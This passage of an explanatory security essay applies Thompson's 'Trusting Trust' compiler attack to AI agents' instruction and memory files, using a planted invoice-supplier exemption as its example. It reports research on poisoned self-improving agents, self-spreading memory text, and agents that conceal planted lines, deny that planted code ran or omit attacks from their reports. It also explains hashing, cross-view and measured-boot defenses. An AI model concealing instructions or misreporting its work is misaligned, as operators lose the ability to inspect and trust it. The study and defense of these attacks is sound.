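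The second trigger makes the attack fragile. If programmers change the compiler's source so much that the trigger no longer matches, the next compiler they build is clean. Attackers can guard against this by using several narrow triggers.

Even if the source is clean, a suspicious programmer could find the change by inspecting the binary, usually with a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions. Wheeler reports that Thompson altered the disassembler too, so that it hid the change, a step the lecture doesn't mention. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, adds that the victims remained unaware even after disassembling the binaries. In the terms used for agents, the change was self-concealing, because the victims were checking the compiler with a program that the same compiler had corrupted.

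Attacks on compilers have also happened outside the laboratory. Wheeler cites Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009 that altered installed copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled.

### The same attack without a compiler

Thompson claimed that programs other than the compiler could carry the attack, and *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) fully demonstrates this. It uses GNU strip, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs and never reads or writes source code. NixOS, a version of Linux, builds all its software starting from roughly twenty ready-made programs, including strip. The researchers altered only that copy of strip and left all source code and build recipes unchanged.

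When NixOS builds a new strip from source, it runs the old strip on the result, so an altered strip can copy its alteration into the new one. NixOS runs the same step on nearly everything else in the distribution. The researchers built a complete graphical installer with the altered strip. Of the 3,791 programs in it that a user can run from the command line, 3,790 carried the alteration, which in this harmless prototype printed a message. Firefox did not, because its build recipe skips strip. Every package built successfully, and no functional test failed.

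Malka and colleagues give three conditions that a program must meet to play the compiler's part:

- People must already trust a copy of it before they build it from source.
- An existing copy must modify the newly built one.
- The modified copy must go on to do the same to later copies.

Of the nearly forty utilities checked that NixOS uses, only one besides strip clearly met all three conditions, a tool that adjusts file paths in finished programs. Two copying tools are plausible candidates. The alteration checks only whether it is running in a program named strip and, if so, infects every suitable file given to that program. It doesn't need to recognize strip's source code, so rewriting that source would not stop it. This removes much of the fragility that Wheeler described. But the results cover only NixOS, and other distributions may not run strip by default.

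These conditions are easier to apply to agents than Thompson's account is, because a program can meet them without being a compiler or reading source code. The invoice agent, or a background job that merges its notes, can meet close equivalents of all three. The company trusts the agent from the first day. The agent's existing notes shape how it rewrites MEMORY.md, and the next session loads the rewritten file and uses it to write the next version. AGENTS.md is in the same position as Firefox, as long as only the finance department edits it.

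### Which premises agents share

Thompson's attack works because people review source code while machines run binary code, so even a reviewer who understood every line of the source would miss the alteration. With an agent's standing instructions, the model receives the same words a person would read in the file, apart from small differences such as stripped comments. The supplier exemption is an English sentence, and a text editor that doesn't depend on the agent will display it. The reader may still mistake it for a legitimate note, but that can happen in any kind of review.

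Thompson's attack also needs a compiler that builds its own replacement. An agent doesn't write its own replacement instructions if people write all of them. When the finance department restores AGENTS.md from an approved copy, the next session loads the clean text, and nothing brings back the old version. MEMORY.md is different because the agent writes it. Suppose the operator deletes the exemption but keeps the daily notes, which show a month of that supplier's invoices paid after a single check. The agent could read those notes, infer a rule and write the exemption again. The exemption's effects would have been enough to restore it after the original sentence was removed, as the number 11 was from the compiler's source. Claude Haiku 4.5 did something close to this in the *Bad Memory* experiment when it treated malicious code from an earlier session as the project's usual style.

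A compiler copies exactly and normally produces the same output from the same input. An agent's model selects what to keep and often rewords it, so a planted line can disappear or change meaning at each rewrite. In *Zombie Agents*, for example, the attack mostly failed once the agent condensed its history into lessons.

When an operator asks an agent to list its own instructions, or to check MEMORY.md for anything odd, the agent plays much the same role as the disassembler, even though it is the thing under suspicion. Thompson had to corrupt a second program to hide his alteration, but a sentence planted in an agent's context can affect both the work and the inspection, because the same model does both with the same context.

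The analogy to Thompson's compiler is strongest when an agent writes its own next version or when someone uses the agent to inspect itself. Two experiments from 2026 tested the first case. In one, agents changed their own tools and instructions, and in the other, agents copied text into each other's files.

### Coding agents that build their own next version

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) attacked three research systems that repeatedly attempt a set of test tasks, study the results and change their own software to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools for itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits its coder's instructions, subject to approval by a committee of three AI reviewers. In Hyperagents, one agent edits another's instructions. The language model inside each system stays the same.

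The attacker supplies the test tasks and can change nothing else. In the main experiment, the tasks asked for programs that fetch a web page over an encrypted connection. Such a program normally checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site and not an impostor. The test servers had certificates that no program should accept by default, so a program could pass only by turning the check off. A clean version of the tasks used valid certificates.

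After several generations, each agent wrote programs for ten ordinary tasks, three times per task. None of the tasks gave any reason to disable the check.

| System | Model | Unsafe programs after poisoned tasks, per run | After clean tasks, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
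| Darwin Gödel Machine, with altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 | Not reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 (one run) | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |

The rates look nearly as deterministic as a compiler's, but they come from the one flaw that worked best. The researchers started with five kinds of security flaw. Three failed in preliminary tests, and a fourth, a planted backdoor, rarely worked because the models treated it as a quirk of the data source. The researchers later tried two more flaws, which partly worked. One of these, turning off digital signature checks, appeared in 43 of 48 programs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 of 48 from Hyperagents and 15 of 48 from SICA.

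The successes with the Darwin Gödel Machine should also count for much less. Its original prompt tells it to make general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and with that prompt it never built the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt, which the attacker they assume could not have done. They needed no such change for the other two systems.

In one of its two runs, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that turned the check off by default, but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 avoided building unsafe defaults in the Darwin Gödel Machine but disabled the check every time in the other two systems, so the harness seems to matter as much as the model. One of the altered Hyperagents, running Sonnet 4.5, turned the check off even in a task named "secure_fetch".

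SICA's review committee did not help. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent that edits the instructions flagged the behavior as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a more cautious rule. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe rule stayed in place to the end. When the researchers added a reviewer dedicated to security, it approved the change in the first generation but blocked it in the second, after which all the test programs were safe. A reviewer that considers the score can reason its way to approving an unsafe change, and an automatic veto would avoid that.

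Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it go on improving itself on other tasks.

| Tasks used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen | SICA, Qwen | Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tasks again | 29 of 30 unsafe | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| The clean version | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark, plus one certificate task | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
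| Tasks designed to penalize this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean tasks had no effect because a program that skips the check still fetches the page, so the agent loses no points. The general security benchmark failed because its certificate task did not mention encrypted connections, so the agent often passed without using the unsafe tool or rule. Only tasks designed by someone who already knew about the flaw made much difference, and only Hyperagents then deleted the unsafe rule. SICA made the rule conditional, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

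Roesner and Kohno compare this persistence with Thompson's. The results look similar to the user, since more rounds of ordinary building don't remove the alteration, but the mechanisms differ. Thompson's compiler puts the alteration back when it compiles clean source, while these agents keep a rule that nothing prompts them to remove. The experiments don't test whether the rule would return after a person deleted it. The unsafe rules were also visible, as English sentences or short pieces of code in the agents' own files, and Roesner and Kohno say that ordinary code review would catch them easily.

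### Text that copies itself into memory files

Thompson designed his second alteration to copy itself. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for text that copies itself from agent to agent. Their main test is a chain of encounters modeled on OpenClaw. Two agents exchange messages for a short session, then the harness wipes the conversation and keeps only their files. These include MEMORY.md and SOUL.md, which the harness puts into the system prompt of every session. The first agent starts with the attacker's text in SOUL.md. The second counts as infected if its files end up containing both the attacker's content and instructions likely to make it pass the text on. Infected agents then meet new ones, for up to ten rounds in some tests.

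The researchers used a language model to write variants of the text and kept those that spread best. Some texts promoted a belief, such as love of whales or the supremacy of AI. Others made the agent take an action, such as saving an advertisement or deleting a user's files.

Many of the belief texts kept spreading but gradually lost their original content, because each agent put the message in its own words and blended it with the helpful persona already in its SOUL.md. After several rounds, a text about American dominance had become a note on the type of computer the agents ran on. The search found a solution similar to Thompson's, which was to include instructions for copying the text word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these texts to quines, or self-reproducing programs. Their infection rate dropped slightly in the second round and then stayed roughly steady.

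An infected agent infected the next agent in 55% of encounters when the text was in SOUL.md, but in only 17% when it was in some other file. The rate was lower mostly because, after the wipe, the agent missed or ignored the directions. A planted line is therefore more dangerous in a file that the loader always reads, such as the invoice agent's MEMORY.md, than in a file the agent has to open.

Susceptibility varied by model, and general ability was a poor guide to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when it found the text in its own SOUL.md, it refused to follow it, removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, but less so when its SOUL.md was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to texts that called for an action, although both had rejected the AI-supremacy text in a separate test with a team of coding agents.

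The best defense was a paragraph added to the standard SOUL.md that warned about patterns of thought that promote their own spread. It gave near-total protection, even when the researchers searched for new texts designed to get past it. In many cases, the agent with the warning persuaded the infected one to clean its own SOUL.md. Mind viruses also spread much less when agents believed they were on a social network, and the researchers found no evidence of highly successful ones on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

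This defense has no equivalent in Thompson's case, because a comment in the source code can't stop an altered compiler. But the warning protects against a narrower threat than the one the supplier exemption poses. The warning was already in place when the text arrived from another agent, whereas an attacker who can edit the file could delete it. The warning also describes text written to spread itself, and the exemption doesn't have to be written that way. If the exemption looks like a useful note, the agent will carry it forward during its normal upkeep of MEMORY.md.

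These texts were not meant to be hidden from the owner, and infected agents often discussed them openly. In the test with coding agents, one infected agent wrote about disguising its network traffic as routine maintenance, but it did so in MEMORY.md, where the researchers read it. Throughout, the researchers measured infection by having a separate model examine the agents' files or conversations. This worked because the text could copy itself but had no control over the tools used to look for it.

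### Thompson's argument at each level of compromise

When Thompson's attack is carried out through text, only the self-copying can work without the operator's help, and only in files the agent writes. Even there it is unreliable, because the agent may drop or garble the text. An operator can find the exemption by reading MEMORY.md in an ordinary editor, so the attack can hide itself only if they rely on the agent to read the file for them. To remove the exemption for good, they must also check the notes and skills the agent wrote while it was in force.

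If the loader is compromised, what people review can again differ from what runs, because the harness adds the exemption after reading a clean MEMORY.md. This is very close to Karger and Schell's initialization trap door. Restoring every instruction file from approved copies does not help, because the harness adds the line again the next morning. The harness's command for listing loaded files is no more reliable than Thompson's disassembler. Reinstalling a clean copy of the harness should remove the alteration, unless the altered agent does the reinstalling or writes the new version. The second possibility is plausible, since Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code already writes much of its own code, with human review.

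An attacker at host level alters the operating system beneath the harness, so the change survives a reinstallation of the harness without having to copy itself. The text editor that exposed the exemption at text level is no longer reliable. Thompson's warning about lower levels applies in full to any inspection on that machine, but not to an inspector who removes the disk and reads it on a trustworthy computer.

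The gap is wider at model level than in Thompson's case. A compiler has source code that someone can rebuild and compare, which is the basis of diverse double-compiling. A model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and no readable text describes what they will do. Replacing all of the invoice agent's files and its harness would leave the altered behavior in place. It is less clear whether the alteration would pass to the provider's next model. It would need a route, such as training data or training code written by the altered model, and neither experiment tested one because both left the models' weights unchanged. The attacker can corrupt inspection more easily. If the operator uses the same model to review the invoice agent's decisions, the reviewer may have the same alteration and approve the payments.

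## What an agent's account of its own instructions is worth

The easiest way to check the invoice agent is to ask it which instructions it is following and whether anything in its notes looks odd. OpenAI recommends a similar question for checking a Codex setup. This works well for finding out why a file didn't load, because nobody has tampered with the answer, but an operator who suspects a planted line can't assume the answer is free of tampering.

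### The circularity argument

The argument against relying on the agent's answer has three premises:

1. The model produces its account from the context, and the context includes any line an attacker has planted.
2. The attacker can add a request to leave that line out of any account.
3. Models comply with such requests often enough to matter.

If all three hold, a compromised agent and a clean one give much the same answer, so the answer is weak evidence about which one the operator has. The operator would have to assume the instructions are sound to believe a report that they are. The report can still be useful, depending on how often a compromised agent discloses the change, which researchers can measure.

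The first premise follows from how harnesses assemble the context, but an agent can report only on text it has already read. If the attacker put the supplier exemption in the body of the invoice-matching skill, an agent questioned at the start of the session would have seen only the skill's one-line description. It would truthfully report that it had seen no such exemption, then read the exemption later when it opened the skill.

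The second premise is hard to dispute, since anyone who can write the exemption can add a sentence demanding secrecy. But that sentence may work against the attacker, because it can make a harmless-looking note look planted, both to a person and to a model.

Most of the uncertainty is in the third premise. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) measured how much a confidentiality instruction changes what agents reveal. In its simulated company, the personal agents of four employees negotiate over workplace chat to staff a project. Two employees have privately messaged friends that they avoid a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment, and their agents can read those messages. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons.

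Without a confidentiality instruction, about 71% of the agents running open-weight models (models that anyone can download) revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. A general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters lowered the share to 29%, and a strong, specific one lowered it to 1%. Under the general instruction, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to lie.

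These agents were protecting their own user's legitimate secret from other people. A model might be less willing to keep a secret from its own operator, so the 1% figure may overstate how well a planted request would work. Other evidence supports *Trilemma*, however. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Interactive Monitoring* that agents questioned by a monitor disclosed an assigned side objective in 28–31% of first answers, but in only 2–4% when instructed to conceal it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that agents can write false memories without telling the user.

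*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that studies of attacks on agents seldom measure whether the agent discloses the attack. In its tests of frontier models, only one attack succeeded, and the agent then reported that the ordinary task had gone well without mentioning the attack. This shows that an agent can leave a successful attack out of its report, but one case is too few to estimate how often that happens.

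### Do models disclose anyway?

Current models often report suspicious text without being asked, but they can miss planted instructions that look routine. In the *Bad Memory* experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 warned the user about a planted rule to recommend a credit card. Gadgil and colleagues quote its reasons: the rule was about finance but sat in a general behavior file, it contradicted a rule elsewhere about staying neutral between brands, and its wording stressed that it was important. The planted instruction to install an insecure package looked like routine setup, and Opus flagged it in only one of ten trials.

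Gadgil and colleagues caution that such explanations may be after-the-fact justifications. If Opus's explanation is roughly right, models report lines that look like attacks, whereas the supplier exemption looks like a note about a supplier.

Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, tested the objection more systematically. They gave four models simple lookup tasks on a simulated notice board, such as finding the status of an invoice. The page with the answer also contained a message addressed to another AI. In the harmful versions, the message called for something the user had not allowed, such as approving the invoice and hiding the approval.

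When the harmful message was in plain text and the user had not asked for reports, the agents mentioned it in 36 of 128 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 29 of its 32 sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The objection therefore holds well for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but poorly for the other three models.

The researchers then added a sentence to the task asking the agent to report any messages it found addressed to other AI agents. Counting only reports that said the message was meant for another AI, a stricter measure, reports rose from 16 of 128 sessions to 127.

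This is the best evidence that asking can work. But the researchers had told the agents to treat the page as evidence, with no authority to change the task, and the message named a different recipient. The invoice agent, by contrast, receives a line in MEMORY.md as one of its own notes. The request for reports also came from the user. If an operator puts such a request in AGENTS.md instead, an attacker may be able to delete it.

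Agents also stay silent about harmful messages when nothing in the text has persuaded them to. In eleven of the plain-text sessions, an agent's private notes showed that it had understood the harmful message, but it completed the task correctly without telling the user about the message. In one of these sessions, Gemini 3 Flash noted that it would not comply, then reported only the status the user had asked for.

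### The Bochum study

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, tested whether coding agents disclose bad guidance in their standing instructions. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, they planted such guidance in CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and recorded what the agents told the developer. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

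Each of the 36 tasks asked the agent to fill in missing code in a real C or C++ project. The tasks covered twelve kinds of security flaw, and the researchers wrote two instruction files for each kind. Both files presented defensive checks, such as confirming that an index lies within an array, as bad engineering, on the grounds that the component that admits the data should already have validated it. One file recommended leaving out such checks, and the other insisted on it. The files avoided the word "security", and the paper doesn't describe them as asking for secrecy.

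Each setup attempted every task once without a file and once with each version. The researchers then ran the project's tests on the code and gave it an input known to trigger the flaw.

The files had no clear effect on security. The share of secure completions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, depending on the setup and the file. Four of the six changes were improvements, and all six could have been due to chance. Of 204 pairs of completions, one with a file and one without, only 30 differed in security. The completion with the file was the insecure one in 15 of those pairs and the secure one in the other 15. If the files had strongly influenced the agents, the split should have been uneven. With a single run per task, a modest effect could still have gone undetected, and the researchers don't conclude that such files are harmless.

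The setups differed much more in what they disclosed. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one of these, the agent explained that it had left out extra bounds checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. Its code was insecure with the file and secure without it. The two OpenCode setups rarely named the file in their final messages, but named it much more often in their reasoning, the working text a model produces before it answers.

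In 18 sessions, the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in its final message in only four of them. Recognizing the attack also didn't reliably protect the code. Compared with the runs without a file, the code went from secure to insecure in three of the 18 sessions and from insecure to secure in two. In one of the three, DeepSeek called the file an adversarial instruction in its reasoning and decided to disregard it, but still wrote insecure code.

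These counts are lower bounds because the researchers searched for specific terms and may have missed paraphrases. Claude Code never called the file an attack in its recorded reasoning, but that record is only a summary.

Claude Code mentioned its CLAUDE.md in two thirds of sessions, but this is not a detection rate, because the agent might mention a harmless file just as often. The study had no harmless file for comparison, although the researchers plan to add one. The mention helps a developer who reads that bounds checks are missing and knows why that is dangerous. The sessions without a mention are also hard to interpret, because the agent had little to disclose if the file had no influence.

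The 18 sessions matter more to an operator. In 14 of them, the agent's reasoning had identified the attack, but a developer reading only the final message would not have known. If the harness that records the reasoning is intact, an operator with access to it should search it instead of relying on the final message.

### What a clean report does to the odds

An example with assumed numbers shows how much the operator learns by asking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has compromised the invoice agent. A clean agent raises a false alarm 1% of the time, and a compromised agent reports the planted line 10% of the time. Otherwise, both report nothing odd.

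Out of 1,000 such agents, 900 are clean and 100 are compromised. The clean ones produce 891 clean reports and 9 false alarms, and the compromised ones produce 90 clean reports and 10 admissions. So:

- Chance of compromise after a clean report: 90 / (90 + 891) = 9.2%
- Chance of compromise after an admission: 10 / (10 + 9) = 53%

A report of something odd raises the estimated probability that the agent is compromised more than fivefold, because a compromised agent is ten times as likely as a clean one to make such a report. A clean report barely changes the estimate, because both kinds of agent usually give one.

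The 10% admission rate is the number an attacker tries to push down. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed and varies it.

| How often a compromised agent admits the change | Chance of compromise after a clean report | Chance of compromise after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.8% | 25% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 30% | 7.3% | 77% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 92% |

The 3% and 30% rows are close to the rates that Shan and colleagues found with and without an instruction to conceal. The 99% row matches the rate that Guey and colleagues found when the user asked for reports of plain-text messages. At that rate a clean report is excellent evidence, so the circularity argument fails. But an operator can't assume a 99% disclosure rate for an agent whose instructions someone may have changed, because the change may itself lower the rate.

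An agent's admission that it has been compromised is informative only while false alarms stay rare. If clean agents raised a false alarm in 9% of reports, an admission would increase the chance of compromise from 10% to only 11%. An operator who keeps telling the agent to look harder for anything suspicious could push the false alarm rate that high.

Asking the agent every morning helps less than it seems to, because the same line in the same file influences every answer. An agent that concealed the exemption on Monday will probably conceal it on Tuesday. If the agent always repeats its first answer, the chance of compromise after 30 clean reports is still 9.2%, compared with about 0.6% if each answer were independent.

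An operator should therefore open MEMORY.md after an admission, but shouldn't cancel a planned inspection because of a clean report.

### Integrity checks that the agent runs

Some users have the agent run a program that checks its files, so that the result comes from a calculation instead of the model's judgment. *Memory Guard*, a skill published under the name Nix, does this by storing SHA-256 hashes of SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and IDENTITY.md in a file inside the agent's workspace and later comparing the current files with them. The user adds a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to run the check before reading any workspace files, and to stop and alert a person if a critical file fails. The user also adds a similar line to HEARTBEAT.md, the agent's list of recurring jobs.

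The hash calculation is sound. Almost everything around it depends on files and software that an attacker may control:

- The order to run the check is in AGENTS.md, one of the files it protects. An attacker who can edit AGENTS.md can remove the order, and a check that never runs raises no alarm.
- The agent cannot run the check before reading AGENTS.md, because it learns of the check by reading AGENTS.md. By then, any planted line is already in the context.
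- The baseline hashes are in the same workspace, so someone who can change a protected file can probably change its recorded hash too.
- The model reports the result. It may skip the check or misstate what the program printed.

Nix's description also lists unauthorized additions to MEMORY.md as something the skill detects, but MEMORY.md is not one of the three files named for hashing. The supplier exemption would not change any of the three hashes.

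A check like this can still catch accidental changes, and careless intruders who overwrite SOUL.md and leave the rest alone. A failure is worth investigating for the same reason an admission is, but a passed check is little better evidence than the agent's own word unless the operator moves the hashing and the baseline outside the agent's reach.

### Comparing two views of the same file

Rootkits are programs that hide an intruder's presence on a computer, often by making the operating system leave certain files out of its listings. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a Microsoft Research tool that finds rootkits by comparing two lists of the files on a disk. One list comes from the usual Windows functions, which a rootkit may have altered, and the other comes from reading the disk's own index directly. If a file appears in the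 index but not in the Windows list, something is hiding it.

The idea, called cross-view comparison, had a precedent on Unix. An administrator could list a folder with the program `ls` and again with `echo *`, which makes the command shell itself produce the list. If an intruder had replaced `ls`, the two lists would differ.

Wang and colleagues contrast cross-view comparison with comparing a system against its earlier state, as a baseline hash check does. Comparison over time catches more kinds of change, but it also flags every legitimate one. Cross-view comparison uses views from a single moment and flags only concealment, which is rare in legitimate programs, so it suits MEMORY.md, which changes every day.

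GhostBuster found the files hidden by all ten file-hiding programs in the test collection, although the programs used six different techniques. Scans on the running machine produced no false alarms about files. The researchers also restarted machines from a clean CD and scanned the disk from there, so that the rootkit couldn't run and interfere. Those scans produced a few false alarms, because Windows had written log files and temporary files between the two readings.

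To do the same with the invoice agent, the operator asks it for a word-for-word copy of the notes it has loaded, opens MEMORY.md in a text editor, and uses a program to compare the two. If the agent follows the planted request and leaves the exemption out of its copy, the comparison shows the missing line. If the agent includes the exemption, the operator can read it in the copy.

A model reproduces text less exactly than a file listing does, so an agent may drop a line or tidy up a sentence even when nobody has tampered with its notes. The harness also causes some harmless differences. Claude Code, for example, loads only the beginning of a long MEMORY.md, so the agent's account may leave out the rest. The operator should first measure how often an agent with untampered notes fails to copy them exactly, because that sets the false-alarm rate.

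The same approach works for checking an agent's account of what it did. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared agents' final reports with the records of a file monitor running outside the agent. Untrusted code planted in the workspace ran in 62 of 90 trials, and 49 of those ended without any mention of the problem. In three final reports, the agent denied that the code had run, though in one of those trials the monitor had logged 19 executions. In ten trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the trace the code left behind, so an inspector who looked only at the final files could have missed it. The planted code contained no text telling the agents to keep quiet.

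Coding agents also have tools that give other views of their instructions, such as Codex's log and Claude Code's command for listing loaded files. Anthropic documents a safe mode that starts a session without CLAUDE.md, skills or automatic memory and turns off most hooks. An operator could have an agent in safe mode inspect MEMORY.md as a document, which is closer to the conditions in which Guey and colleagues got reports in 127 of 128 sessions. All of these views come from the harness, so they are only as trustworthy as the harness.

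### Where cross-view comparison fails

Soon after GhostBuster appeared, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska set out the limits of the method in *Thoughts about Cross-View based Rootkit Detection* (2005). She points out that a rootkit can falsify the low-level reading of the disk too, so the detector has to read from a layer beneath the rootkit. A rootkit can also reveal its files to the detector while hiding them from everything else, so that the two lists match, or it can intercept the results on their way to the user.

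For an agent, the level of compromise determines whether the operator's outside view is really outside.

| Level | Agent's copy of its notes | MEMORY.md in a text editor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-level | Leaves out the exemption | Contains the exemption | The comparison finds it |
| Loader-level | Leaves out the exemption that the harness added | Clean | The views match and the comparison fails |
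| Host-level | Leaves out the exemption | Clean, because the operating system shows the editor a clean version | The comparison fails on that machine |
| Model-level | Nothing to leave out | Clean | The comparison fails, since no file contains the exemption |

When a line is added at loader level, the comparison can still reveal it if the agent fails to conceal it. The agent's copy will then contain a sentence that the file does not, which is as suspicious as a missing line. To find the added line reliably, the operator has to compare MEMORY.md with a copy of the context captured outside the harness.

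At host level, reading the disk from another machine is the equivalent of using GhostBuster's clean CD. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated by software on a larger one, the operator can shut it down and read its disk from the larger machine. Wang and colleagues did this with an infected virtual machine and found every hidden file with no false alarms. This method doesn't help if the attacker controls the larger machine, or if the altered operating system adds the exemption only as it passes the file to the harness. In the second case, MEMORY.md on the disk is clean, and the evidence is in the operating system's own files.

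Even at the text level, the comparison detects only concealment. *Strider GhostBuster* (2004), an earlier report from the same Microsoft group, concludes, "The best way to hide is not trying to hide." An exemption that comes with no request for secrecy appears in both views, so the comparison program reports no difference.

Wang and colleagues dealt with this by running their comparison inside an antivirus scanner. The comparison revealed malware that hid from the scanner, and the scanner checked the rest against its list of known threats. For the invoice agent, the scanner's replacement would need to be a reader in the finance department who knows that nobody agreed to exempt that supplier. A general-purpose reviewer, human or AI, could read the sentence several times and find nothing wrong with it.

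An overseer outside the company can't make the comparison without the operator's help. The operator supplies the copy of MEMORY.md and may also control what the agent says, so an operator who added the exemption can make the copy and the agent's account match.

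## Measuring instructions before the agent reads them

By the time an operator compares the agent's copy of its notes with MEMORY.md, the agent has read those notes, and a planted line may already be influencing it. An operator can instead use a program outside the model to hash each file before the model reads it, and store the hashes where software that runs later can't rewrite them. Computer makers have long used this method, called measured boot, to record what a machine loads when it starts.

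### Measured boot and secure boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware built into the machine loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system, which loads everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a protected record. This leaves evidence of unapproved software but doesn't stop it from starting. In secure boot, each stage checks the next one's digital signature and refuses to run it if the signature is missing or invalid.

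The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) applies both ideas to ordinary files. Its documentation, *IMA and EVM Concepts*, compares IMA's measurement feature to measured boot and its appraisal feature to secure boot. When a program opens a file, measurement hashes the file and logs the result, so an independent verifier has to read the log. Appraisal compares the file with a stored hash or signature and denies access if they don't match, so it works on a single machine without a verifier.

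Appraisal would stop the invoice agent's harness from opening an AGENTS.md that lacked a valid signature from the finance department. If the system used measurement alone, the harness would load the altered file, and the operator would find out only by checking the log. Appraisal suits AGENTS.md because the finance department knows in advance what the file should contain, but it doesn't suit MEMORY.md because nobody can approve notes that the agent hasn't written yet.

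### How a register keeps the record

The hashes need to go somewhere that later software cannot edit. Most business computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or an equivalent function in the processor's firmware. The industry standard for TPMs is the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019).

A TPM contains platform configuration registers, each of which holds a single hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register used for measured boot. It can only extend the register, which means sending the TPM the hash of a new item. The TPM then calculates:

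new value = H(old value || H(item))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two bit strings end to end. The register starts at a fixed value, usually zero, when the machine powers on.

The table applies this rule to the invoice agent's five parts. SHA-256 values are too long to follow by hand, so the last two columns use a toy rule, which multiplies the old value by 3, adds the item's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The items' made-up numbers are 12 for the harness, 45 for the system prompt, 8 for AGENTS.md, 30 for MEMORY.md and 71 for the skill. The supplier exemption changes the number for MEMORY.md from 30 to 65.

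| Item | Real rule | Toy value, clean | Toy value, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harness | R1 = H(R0 \|\| H(harness)) | 12 | 12 |
| System prompt | R2 = H(R1 \|\| H(system prompt)) | 81 | 81 |
| AGENTS.md | R3 = H(R2 \|\| H(AGENTS.md)) | 57 | 57 |
| MEMORY.md | R4 = H(R3 \|\| H(MEMORY.md)) | 7 | 42 |
| Skill | R5 = H(R4 \|\| H(skill)) | 92 | 3 |

The added line changes R4 and therefore R5, although the skill is the same. The loading order also affects the result. If the harness loads AGENTS.md before the system prompt, the clean agent's final value is 8 instead of 92, even though neither text has changed. This is useful because the order of an agent's instructions can affect which one the model follows when two conflict.

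To hide the exemption, an attacker would have to bring the register from 3 back to 92. Under the toy rule, they could easily do this by loading one more file with the number 83, because 3 × 3 + 83 = 92. With SHA-256, the attacker would need an item that produces one particular 256-bit value, which would take around 2^256 guesses. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then starts measuring from the beginning. Software can reset a few of a TPM's registers, so an operator shouldn't use those for this purpose.

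A wrong final value doesn't show which item changed, so the computer also keeps a log of every item and its hash in ordinary storage. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows such a log from an Ubuntu machine, with 136 entries measured during a single start. A verifier applies the rule to the logged hashes and compares the result with the register. Suppose the attacker edits the log so that the entry for MEMORY.md is 30 again. The verifier's calculation then gives 92, but the register holds 3, so the log must be false. If the log is genuine, the verifier can find the changed item by comparing each hash with its baseline, but must open MEMORY.md to read the exemption.

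### Who does the hashing

If the harness did all the hashing, an altered harness could record the expected hash for every file, including its own program. The operating system therefore hashes the harness before running it, and the harness hashes the text it loads. An altered harness can still record a false hash for MEMORY.md, but it can't remove its own hash, which is already in the register.

According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, IMA's first entry is a hash of TPM registers 0 to 9, which hold the measurements taken as the machine boots. IMA typically adds its own entries to register 10. The chain of measurements therefore runs from the firmware through the kernel to the files that programs open. Its root of trust is the first piece of firmware together with the TPM.

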